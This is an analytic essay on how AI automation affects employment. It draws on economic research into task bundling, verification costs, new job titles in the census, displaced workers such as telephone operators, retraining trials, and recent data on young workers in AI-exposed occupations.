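Suppose a product takes ten steps, each done by a different worker who gets it right 95% of the time, and the product works only if every step is right. About 60% of the products work. If machines take over nine of the steps and do them perfectly, 95% work. Now suppose the remaining worker takes more care and gets her step right 99% of the time. Before automation, her extra care would have raised the share of working products by 2.5 percentage points. After it, the gain is 4 points, because other people's mistakes no longer spoil the product when she gets her step right. Autor made the general point in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes: when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. The gain depends on how well the machines work. If they got each of the nine steps right only 90% of the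 time, her extra care would add 1.5 points.

*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, adds that a worker's time is limited. When a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the others and can do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. For example, a manager who no longer schedules meetings can prepare better for a difficult negotiation. The value of automating one task therefore depends on which others the firm has already automated, and a firm may do best to adopt several tools at once or none.

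This is a problem for the usual way of measuring a job's exposure to AI, which adds up the tasks AI can do. The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains* gives the example of a job with ten tasks, nine of them highly automatable. The job counts as 90% exposed, so little of it seems likely to survive, but the tenth task may limit the quality of everything else.

### A job of ten tasks

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI does 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans asks in *The Last Ten Per Cent* when that would leave people with more productive jobs and when it would just leave fewer people employed.

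Suppose that writing a report takes ten one-hour tasks and that each worker works 40 hours a week. If machines do n of the ten tasks instantly, perfectly and for free, each worker produces 40/(10 − n) reports a week.

The number of jobs depends on how many more reports customers buy as the price falls. The table starts with 100 workers. It assumes that hourly pay stays the same and that the price falls in line with the hours of human work. The last three columns differ in the assumed change in sales each time the price halves.

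| Tasks automated | Reports per worker per week | Jobs if sales rise by 41% | Jobs if sales double | Jobs if sales rise by 183% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| 5 | 8 | 71 | 100 | 141 |
| 8 | 20 | 45 | 100 | 224 |
| 9 | 40 | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| 10 | No longer limited by workers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a job made up of ten equal tasks, automating the first raises output per worker by 11%, while automating the ninth doubles it, because it halves the work that remains. If demand responds strongly to lower prices, the firm employs three times as many people once machines do nine of the tasks as it did when they did none. If demand responds weakly, it employs only a third as many. Automating the tenth task eliminates every job, however strong the demand.

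The gains from automation may arrive even later than in the table. *Workflows and Automation* describes tasks that make a worker better at other tasks. A radiologist who stopped reading ordinary scans might get worse at the difficult ones, so she may keep reading ordinary scans even after a machine can read them. When machines can do only a few of these linked tasks, output rises little or not at all, and most of the gain comes when they can do the rest.

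### Checking the work and answering for it

The last task is often checking what the machine did. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify it. In their model,

cost to verify = wage × (time until mistakes show ÷ checker's experience)

A programmer can find out in seconds whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but people still gain experience slowly. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect pay to shift towards people who can check AI's work and accept responsibility for it. Experienced checkers are faster but cost more, which may make checking too expensive for some tasks.

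| | A person can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does the work and people check it | Firms are tempted to use AI unchecked |
| Costly to automate | People do the work, and others can check it | People do the work, and nobody can easily check it |

The top right of the table is a problem for anyone who hopes to earn a living by checking, because a firm may save money by skipping the check, especially if its mistakes hurt other people. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. AI is taking the routine work that beginners learn from, and experts who correct a machine help train it to replace them.

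People can also be bad at checking a computer's work. In a 2004 trial, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without the software found 68%. Many seemed to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer. Checking adds work too. "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI," a radiologist said in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026).

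Insurance protects radiologists' jobs more than their skill at checking does. Many American malpractice policies cover only diagnoses that a licensed physician has reviewed, so a hospital that let software sign its reports would carry the risk itself. This protection can weaken if a software maker accepts liability. IDx-DR, a program that screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, works without a doctor reading the image, and its maker agrees to cover damages if a clinic has followed the instructions. However, the program works only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and only with sharp photographs.

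### Bundles that are costly to split

Employers pay for whole jobs, and separating one task from the rest can cost more than it saves. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, where AI can either help a worker who does both or do one alone and leave her the other. Her job narrows if the tasks are cheap to separate (a weak bundle), but if separating them is expensive (a strong bundle), she keeps the whole job and a larger share of what customers pay.

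In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, which draws on the three economists' 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, Garicano explains what makes a bundle of tasks strong. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance which task will come up, as when a customer calls about a simple bug that turns out to be a serious problem with the account. A customer service firm in Hangzhou has used its own AI model for two years and still needs human agents, partly because switching between person and machine would cost too much. In other jobs, doing one task improves another, as when a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. And when AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it may be hard to tell whose mistake ruined it, so clients want one person to answer for the whole.

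American travel agents had a weak bundle of tasks, because customers could easily book flights themselves online. Employment at travel agencies is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who stayed moved up into planning expensive trips, and average earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Moving up market worked for this minority, but it may not keep working, since people now ask Claude to plan complicated trips.

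A job's tasks stay strongly bundled only while separating them is expensive. In a talk reported in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano identified unbundling as the main threat to workers. If AI gets better at keeping track of context, firms could pass work between people and machines more cheaply, and little of the original job might remain.

Handovers between people and AI can also lead firms to automate steps that people do more cheaply. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study work that consists of a sequence of steps. Suppose AI is better at the first and third steps, and the middle one costs $5 if a person does it and $7 if AI does. Someone must also check each unbroken run of AI work, at $4 per check. If the person does the middle step, there are two runs to check, so the middle step and the checks cost $13.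 If AI does all three steps, there is only one check and they cost $11, so the firm gives AI the middle step too. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. This fits their theory, but it may also be because neighbouring steps resemble each other.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a strong bundle can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a law partner who can get case research from AI might keep all her own work and stop hiring the junior who did the research.

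### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Losing tasks can also change a job's pay. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that the effect depends on whether the remaining work takes more or less expertise than before. They compared two kinds of clerk who had lost some of their tasks to computers.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What machines took | Filing and basic arithmetic | Tracking stock and calculating prices |
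| What people kept | Reconciling difficult accounts, solving problems | Counting and stocking |
| Real hourly wage, 1980–2018 | +39% | −13% |
| Employment, 1980–2018 | −32% | +175% |

When accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, fewer people were qualified for the work that remained. Inventory clerks lost their expert tasks, which opened the job to more people. By these figures, total wages paid to accounting clerks fell by about 5%, while those paid to inventory clerks more than doubled.

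To see whether the pattern held more widely, Autor and Thompson tracked 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They compared each occupation's tasks in the government's 1977 job dictionary with those in its 2018 database (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They judged how expert a task was from the words in its description, on the theory that specialised work needs specialised vocabulary. By this measure, operating diagnostic imaging equipment is more expert than greeting customers (MIT Sloan, *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*).

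Occupations that required one standard deviation more expertise paid 16% to 31% more, even when compared with occupations of a similar type whose workers had similar education. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by that much over time, its wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to lose both jobs and pay.

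This helps explain why routine jobs have shrunk without always paying less. But the 39% rise is in the occupation's average pay, and many of the people in it changed. If the least qualified clerks left, the average would have risen even if nobody got a raise. The number of inventory clerks may also have grown because online shopping created warehouses that needed them. And measuring expertise by vocabulary probably undervalues skills that people describe in plain words, such as calming a frightened patient.

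The same tool can take simple tasks from one worker and expert tasks from another. Autor and Thompson use the example of AI that writes code. Routine coding is a chore that keeps a senior engineer from designing systems, but it is a junior engineer's main skill. They expect senior pay to rise and junior pay to fall, perhaps with more people entering the field. Catalini and colleagues worry that the entry-level work will disappear. Who is right depends on whether firms still want juniors, at a lower wage, when AI writes most of the code.

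Automation can also make an occupation easier to enter and later make it more specialized. Amazon's inventory software took much of the thinking out of warehouse work, which let far more people do it. The company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and the remaining jobs may become fewer, more technical and better paid.

### When the last task goes

One objection is that this protection ends when machines can do the remaining tasks. In the ten-task example, employment can triple and then fall to zero in a single step. Similarly, in chess, teams of people and computers briefly beat both the best people and the best computers, until computers improved and human partners no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way.

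Defenders of moving up can reply that the last task may take a long time to automate, giving people time to find other work. This is a good reply when only one occupation is affected, since a displaced teller can become a loan officer. It is weaker if many occupations reach their last tasks at the same time, because the workers would then compete for the same openings.

Pay may give little warning of job losses. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), as automation nears completion, the number of jobs people hold and the total income from them shrink at the same rate. Average income per remaining job can therefore hold steady, or even rise, while most jobs disappear. Although a radiologist's $571,000 salary is good evidence that hospitals want radiologists today, it doesn't reliably indicate how many they will want in 2040.

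The objection may even understate the risk, because a job can disappear before machines learn its last task. Phones made the bank counter unnecessary for most people, so tellers lost work that no machine had mastered, such as chatting to customers. Radiology could change in a similar way. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this, arguing that patients would bear the risk. But if regulators allowed AI to clear normal screening mammograms on its own, a hospital would need no radiologist to read, check or sign for them. Radiologists who spend their days on difficult cases and talking to surgeons would still have most of their work, while those who read screening scans from home could lose nearly all of theirs.

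## Whether new kinds of work keep appearing

A bank teller whose job disappears can move up only if there is other work to do. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new work keeps appearing because inventors create tasks that people do better than machines. A record that the US Census Bureau has kept for nearly a century provides a partial test of this.

### Counting new job titles

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words. Census Bureau coders sort the answers into a few hundred occupations, using an index of about 30,000 job titles. When coders repeatedly find a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of the index up to 2018 and excludes additions that only reworded an existing title. The new titles included airplane designer (1950),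 mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and sommelier (2010).

As with the sommelier, a job title can enter the index long after people start doing the work. The Wright brothers listed themselves as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventors in the next one, but "airplane designer" took another four decades to enter the index. Many new titles describe old activities that have become more specialised or more popular, such as nail care. So the index mostly records when a kind of work became common, which is probably what matters to someone looking for a job.

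Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. Public census files give each worker's broad occupation but not the exact title, so the researchers assume that workers are spread evenly across an occupation's titles. If 10 of 200 titles are new, they count 5% of the workers as doing new work. That is too many if new titles have fewer workers than old ones, which seems likely.

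A follow-up, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), used confidential survey records that include workers' own descriptions of their jobs. It found that 18.3% of workers between 2011 and 2023 had titles added since 1970, meaning their work had previously been too rare to list. The shortcut gives about one in three for the same share, so the 60% is probably too high as well, though perhaps by less, since older titles have had longer to attract workers. The direct count may be a little low, because the researchers required a closer match before classing a job as new.

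It is much harder to tell whether new work is appearing faster or slower than it used to. In 1950, 7.2% of workers had titles added in the previous two decades, about the same pace per decade as the recent figure. But *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents two series that moved in opposite directions between 1990 and 2000. The share of work in titles added during the previous decade rose from 3.8% to 11.4% in the series based on data from *New Frontiers*, and fell from 8.2% to 4.4% in the series by the economist Jeffrey Lin. Part of the difficulty is that the Census Bureau barely updated its index in 1990 or 2010, apparently because it had other priorities.

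### From the middle to the two ends

Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including many middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. After 1980, far less new work was middle-paid. For college graduates, new professional work fully offset this decline. For people without a college education, the replacement was mostly low-paid personal and health services, with a little professional work. So the middle of the job market shrank partly because computers took over old jobs and partly because fewer new ones appeared there.

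Office work shows that new kinds of work can grow for decades before they decline. Typists, secretaries, bookkeepers and office machine operators were among the occupations that added job titles and workers quickly between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, typists and secretaries added few titles and lost ground in employment. Someone who became a typist at 20 in 1950 was 50 when the decline began, but someone who did so at 20 in 1975 was 25, with most of their working life ahead.

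### What new work pays

Workers with job titles added since 1970 earn about 17% more than other workers, mostly because new titles are common in well-paid occupations. When Autor and colleagues compared people of similar education and age in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap shrank to 1.8%. The remaining gap was 3.9% for titles that arose from new technology, such as database administrator, and 1.0% for others, such as drama therapist.

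The pay gap also depends on how new the job title is. The table compares pay between 2011 and 2023 for workers with newer titles and similar workers whose titles already existed in 1970.

| When the title was added | All new titles | Linked to technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | about 0 | −1.3% |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6% | +4.0% | +0.9% |
| 2000–2018 | +4.8% | +9.6% | +3.1% |

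Autor and colleagues think that new work pays more because few people know how to do it yet, and that the premium fades as others learn or as demand for the skill declines. The table fits this explanation, but it compares different titles at one time, not the same titles as they age. The newest titles may be for work that would pay more even if it weren't new, or abler people may choose them. If the explanation is right, though, a worker who moves up once and stays in that job will eventually earn about what everyone else does.

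### Tools that help and tools that replace

*New Frontiers* also examines where new work comes from, using the text of American patents issued since 1920. Autor and colleagues identified inventions that might replace workers by looking for patents whose wording resembled descriptions of workers' tasks. For example, a patent for an automatic mail processor matched the work of mail handlers. They identified inventions that might help workers by looking for patents that resembled job titles, which often name what an occupation produces. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the occupation that includes nail technicians.

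Occupations with 10% more of the helpful patents gained about 2% more new titles in a decade. The replacing patents made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the helpful ones. The two kinds also had opposite effects on employment. To separate cause from effect, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier, which should not have been a response to later changes in the job market. The table gives the effect of 10% more patents of each kind on an occupation's employment growth per decade.

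| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents that help workers | +0.5% | +0.3% |
| Patents that replace workers | −0.3% (may be zero) | −0.5% |

After 1980, each 10% increase in helpful patents also came with a smaller rise in new job titles, about 1.4% compared with 2.6% before. Autor and colleagues conclude that automation "may be pulling ahead". Their caution is justified, because the estimates overlap and occupations that attract one kind of patent usually attract the other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

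Inventions lead to some new work, but new work also appears where people spend money. Changes in the age of the population sped up the arrival of new job titles in fields such as practical nursing, while competition from Chinese imports slowed it in the most exposed occupations. Government spending can also create new work. In 1950, the share of workers with new titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties where the government had financed large factories during the Second World War than in similar counties. There had been no such gap in 1940. The effect is modest compared with the 7.2% of all workers who had new titles in 1950, but it suggests that the supply of new work is not fixed.

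### Automation pulls ahead

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, measured the race between automation and new tasks using the labour share in each American industry. Suppose an industry pays 60% of its income to workers, and changes in wages and machine prices alone should have raised this to 61%. If the share falls to 58% instead, they count the missing three points as displacement, reasoning that machines must have taken over some tasks. If it rises to 63%, they count the extra two points as reinstatement, the effect of new tasks for workers. Adding up the industries gives the effect on the country's total demand for labour.

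| Effect on demand for labour, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net | −0.01% | −0.35% |

In the forty years before 1987, new tasks created work for people at almost exactly the rate that automation removed it. Over the next thirty years, automation took over tasks faster and new tasks arrived more slowly, which together reduced labour demand by about 10%. Productivity also grew more slowly in this period, so workers gained less from cheaper production.

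Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these numbers from changes in each industry's labour share that prices can't explain, not from counts of tasks. They treat increases as reinstatement and decreases as displacement. A firm that gains the power to charge higher prices, or moves its most labour-intensive work abroad, can therefore look as if it has automated. They also assume that within any five years an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both. If an industry did both, the method records only the difference, so the true amounts of displacement and reinstatement could each be larger.

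The patent study and this one both suggest that automation has outpaced the creation of new work since the 1980s. Because they use different data and have different weaknesses, their agreement makes the conclusion more believable than either study would alone. New work can therefore keep appearing, as the job titles show, without making up for the work lost to automation.

### Work that AI has created

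The latest edition of the index available to Autor and colleagues dates from 2018, so it contains none of the work that followed ChatGPT. Esposito and Zhang gather some early figures on that work. Both work for micro1, a company that supplies people to train AI systems, so they have an interest in finding that AI creates work.

The data firm Revelio Labs found from online profiles that the number of people in AI-related roles grew by 19% between November 2022 and August 2026, compared with 3% for all other roles. These growth rates do not show how many people work in AI-related roles, and some of those roles, such as machine learning engineer, are older than ChatGPT.

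Training AI is more clearly new work. AI companies pay contractors to write examples, grade models' answers and correct their mistakes. Esposito and Zhang cite a *New York Times* report that one supplier pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, so many probably work part-time. If the supplier paid that much every day, it would spend about $1.5 billion a year, enough for roughly 21,000 jobs at average American pay. Esposito and Zhang estimate that the whole industry provides tens of thousands of full-time jobs, in a country with about 160 million people on payrolls.

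AI may be creating more work indirectly, by making it easier to start a company. Esposito and Zhang report two studies in which the number of new firms rose by 10% to 20% in the industries where AI can help most with starting a firm. But the new firms are smaller. Through March 2026, the industries most exposed to AI had created no more jobs at new workplaces than other industries had.

That may be too early to look. Firms founded from 1978 onwards, just after the first mass-market personal computers, employed 42% of American workers on company payrolls by 1998, though computers were far from the only reason. New work also shows up late in the statistics, because payrolls leave out contractors and founders working alone. Esposito and Zhang simulated an economy in which AI spreads over seven years and working hours dip by 0.23% before recovering. If new work takes one to three years to reach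 the statistics, the measured dip is 0.6% to 1.0%.

They concede that the payroll data would look the same if AI had no effect on jobs. People could use the argument that new work exists but is not yet visible to explain away disappointing figures for years, so the argument needs a date by which the work should appear in the data. In their simulation, the measured recovery comes within about 8 to 12 years.

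Some of the work that AI created has already changed or disappeared. Firms advertised for "prompt engineers" in 2023, but the job had largely faded by 2025, as models became better at interpreting requests and other workers learned to write their own prompts. In September 2025 the AI company xAI laid off about 500 general data labellers and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Specialist tutoring is an example of moving up within a new occupation, but the tutors are paid to teach the AI their speciality, much as workers' records train their replacements in Farboodi and colleagues' model. Both changes happened within about three years of ChatGPT's release, but two cases are too few to show how long AI-created work typically lasts.

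### Does the past record still apply?

When Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021) presented an early version of *New Frontiers*, they quoted Susskind's prediction that people will retreat to an "ever-shrinking set of activities". The job titles are good evidence that this did not happen between 1940 and 2018, when people left farms and mines for a wider range of work. But the machines of those decades were built or programmed for particular tasks. The objection is that if a machine can learn a new task as quickly as people can, the record is no evidence of what happens next.

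"Nothing" is too strong, because the evidence that new work follows spending does not depend on what machines can do. As populations age, people will go on wanting new kinds of care, and much of that is hands-on work that robots do badly. The record is weaker evidence about who will do the new work. The census index lists only work that people do, so it omits tasks that machines performed from the start, such as filtering spam or choosing which video to show next. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that inventions may create new tasks for machines, which they could not measure. The 60% and 18.3% figures therefore don't measure the fraction of new tasks that went to people, which is what the objection is about.

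AI also improves at many tasks at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), experienced workers judged AI's output on more than 6,000 job tasks. The results suggest that AI is unlikely to overtake people suddenly across large groups of tasks from one year to the next, but will get better at a wide range of text-based work. That gives workers some warning, but it also means AI will probably already be fairly good at a new task that mostly involves reading and writing.

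How long a new task stays with people matters as much as how many new tasks appear. Suppose each year brings new tasks equal to 0.5% of all work, and people keep each one for 40 years. In the long run, these tasks make up 20% of all work (0.5% × 40). If machines take over each task after five years instead, the share is 2.5%, and eight times as much new work would have to appear every year to restore the 20% share. Counting new job titles would not reveal the difference, because the same number would appear either way.

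### Measuring how long new work lasts

The most useful data would therefore record when people first did a task for pay and when machines took over most of it. Researchers could then see whether the gap is shorter for tasks that appeared in 2020 than for those that appeared in 1980. The census index can't provide the second date, because the Census Bureau doesn't systematically remove old titles. Researchers could instead use workers' own job descriptions to count, year by year, how many people hold the titles added in each period and see how soon the number peaks. Autor and colleagues suggest using these descriptions to spot new specialities without waiting for the index.

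Studies of AI use often have the opposite problem, because they start from a fixed list of tasks. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) acknowledges that such a list can't include the new work that AI agents create, and suggests updating it using job advertisements and records of what agents do.

Esposito and Zhang propose dividing the paid hours in new activities by the paid hours that automation removes. A ratio above one would mean that new work exceeds the losses. Their rough estimate for 1990 to 2018 is 1.09 if losses include occupations that grew more slowly than average, and 2.92 if they include only those that shrank. But the calculation uses the same shortcut that nearly doubled the estimate of new work since 1970. If the error is as large here, the 1.09 would fall to about 0.6. The ratio for AI would be even harder to calculate, since someone must estimate how many hours people would have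 worked without AI.

A more direct test of the objection would give AI systems and trained people two sets of tasks of similar length and difficulty, one long established and the other less than a year old. If people did much better than AI on the new tasks but not on the old ones, they would still have the head start that Acemoglu and Restrepo assume. Repeating the test every year with new tasks would show whether that head start was shrinking.

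## Whether displaced people reach the new work

New work helps displaced workers only if they can get it. Counts of job titles can't show whether they do, because the people in the new jobs may have been at school when the old ones disappeared. Researchers have to follow individuals to find out, sometimes for decades.

### The telephone operators

In the early 1900s, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected calls by hand at a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switching across more than half of the American network, and most of these jobs disappeared.

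AT&T automated its telephone exchanges in different cities at different times. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) used this to separate the effect of the machines from other changes in those decades, comparing young women in cities that had switched with those in cities that had not. Women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those who reached it before. Clerical work and lower-skilled service work grew enough to make up for the lost operator jobs, and some of that growth was in new categories of work.

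Feigenbaum and Gross followed women who worked as telephone operators from one census to the next, using genealogical records because many changed their surnames when they married. Ten years later, operators whose cities had switched to mechanical dialing were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working than operators whose cities had not.

The "move up market" argument therefore held for the younger generation but not for many people in the one before it. A 12-year-old girl whose city switched could learn to type before she looked for work. A 28-year-old operator had spent years building a skill that employers no longer needed, and she was competing for typing jobs with 18-year-olds.

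### What losing a job costs

The economist Guido Matias Cortes followed American workers through the computer era in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (2016), using a survey that has interviewed the same families since the 1960s. When people left routine jobs, the more able tended to move into professional and managerial work, and the less able into manual work such as cleaning and food service. People who stayed in routine jobs had slower pay growth than people who stayed in any other kind of work.

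Routine employment in the United States fell mainly because fewer people without jobs moved into it, according to *The Dynamics of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2020), in which Cortes and three co-authors matched individuals' answers in the American labour force survey from one month to the next. Much of the decline therefore happened without workers leaving routine jobs.

People in slowly declining occupations lose less than one might fear. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), Per-Anders Edin and colleagues used records of the whole Swedish workforce to compare people whose occupations later shrank with similar people whose occupations did not. Those in the shrinking occupations earned 2% to 5% less in total between 1986 and 2013, and the lowest earners in each of these occupations lost about 8% to 11%. In the Netherlands, James Bessen and colleagues found in *What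 Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* that existing staff at those firms lost about 9% of one year's earnings over five years. Their hourly pay hardly changed, but more of them left and then spent time out of work. Older workers lost the most.

Mass layoffs can reduce workers' earnings for years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used Pennsylvania administrative records to follow people who had spent at least six years at a firm and left while it was cutting staff. Years later, they still earned about 25% less than similar workers who had kept their jobs. Losses are larger when unemployment is high. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that men who lost jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings when unemployment was below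 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%.

Most mass layoffs aren't caused by automation, so these figures don't measure its cost. But technology seems to make any layoff worse. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) uses the skills employers asked for in online job ads to measure how fast each occupation was changing. It attributes 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lack the skills their old occupation now requires move to lower-paid occupations where they can still use what they know.

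### What retraining adds

Retraining is the obvious remedy, and researchers have tested it in randomised trials. The largest American trial, which Mathematica reported in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), randomly assigned more than 30,000 jobseekers to different amounts of help. One-to-one help from staff raised earnings, but adding an offer of money for training did not raise them further within 30 months. Many people without the offer found training elsewhere, so the trial did not cleanly compare training with no training. Thirty months may also be too short to show gains for people who spent the first year in a classroom.

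Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) studied the American programme that gives training and income support to workers who lose jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approve more applications than others, and groups of workers are assigned to officials almost at random, so Hyman compared workers who drew lenient officials with those who drew strict ones. He found that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years, but the yearly gain had shrunk to nothing by the end of that period.

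What people study makes a large difference. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) estimated that a year of community college in Washington State raised displaced workers' long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. A year of technical, maths and science courses raised them by 14% for men and 29% for women, while other courses raised them little or not at all. The study was not a randomised trial, and people who finish a year of maths may differ from those who don't.

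The best trial results come from programmes that work with local employers to train people for a particular industry. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four such trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found earnings gains of 14% to 39% in the year after training, mostly because participants moved up into better-paid industries and occupations. The programmes also screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so nobody knows whether the gains would hold for a laid-off 55-year-old who would not have passed the screening.

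### Young workers and AI

When routine jobs declined, employers stopped hiring rather than laying people off, and the same may be happening with AI. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, revised in August), which uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how many of their tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up, and divides them into five groups.

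Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs now have 19% fewer young people than if they had grown as fast as the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened since then.

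Older workers show no such gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6%. Firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs are quitting or losing them less often than before, as are other young workers. Young people's employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, and is flat or rising in those where people mostly work through tasks with it.

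Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive. They suggest a plausible reason for the age pattern: AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what new graduates have, while experienced workers also know things they learned by doing the job.

Young people who miss out on AI-exposed jobs mostly find other work, often at lower pay. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that for new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, employment was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13% lower, partly because they went into lower-paying sectors.

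Moving to new work has become harder for experienced people who lose a job in an exposed occupation. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because unemployed people are taking longer to find work, not because more people are losing their jobs. But AI is not the whole reason. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute about half of the fall in job finding since mid-2023 to workers in less exposed occupations. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), the share of jobseekers who have been looking for six months or more is above its pre-pandemic level for most age and education groups.

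### After one release

AI agents, which use other software to do multi-step work, are newer than chatbots and closer to doing a junior employee's job. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure agents' effect on hiring at listed American companies in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*. They used data from OpenRouter, a service offering access to more than 400 AI models, and 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 firms.

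They measured each firm's exposure by estimating how much its share price moved in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly, after adjusting for overall market movements. The reasoning is that investors know things about a firm's prospects with AI that lists of tasks leave out. They then looked at what happened after September 29, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which made agents considerably more capable.

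Before the release, firms with more exposure advertised jobs at much the same rate as others. Afterwards they fell behind every month. A firm with one standard deviation more exposure had 4.73% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, or roughly 16 fewer a month for the average firm in the sample, which posted about 334. The drop was 4.5% for jobs below senior level, but too small to distinguish from zero for senior jobs. Advertised wages and the number of advertisements asking for experience with AI tools hardly changed.

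The timing is good evidence that something about agents mattered, since the exposure figures date from before the release. Firms with high exposure also later mentioned AI agents more often in their official filings. But the measure comes from only 26 weeks of share prices, starting around the beginning of April 2025, when tariff announcements were making the market volatile. A firm whose shares fell because of tariffs might well have cut hiring later for the same reason. Borri and colleagues get similar results with a 20-week window, which would leave out April and so removes much of this concern. A harder problem is that job advertisements can fall without jobs falling, because firms can fill posts without advertising them and advertise posts that they never fill.

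### Studies that find little

In its October 14, 2026 update, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the group in which an effect of AI should be easiest to see, people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. They compared unemployment with earlier summers because this group's rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. Unemployment had not jumped, nor had it risen significantly compared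 with older graduates or young people without a degree. They still found no significant increase when they included graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't actively searching, whom the official rate leaves out.

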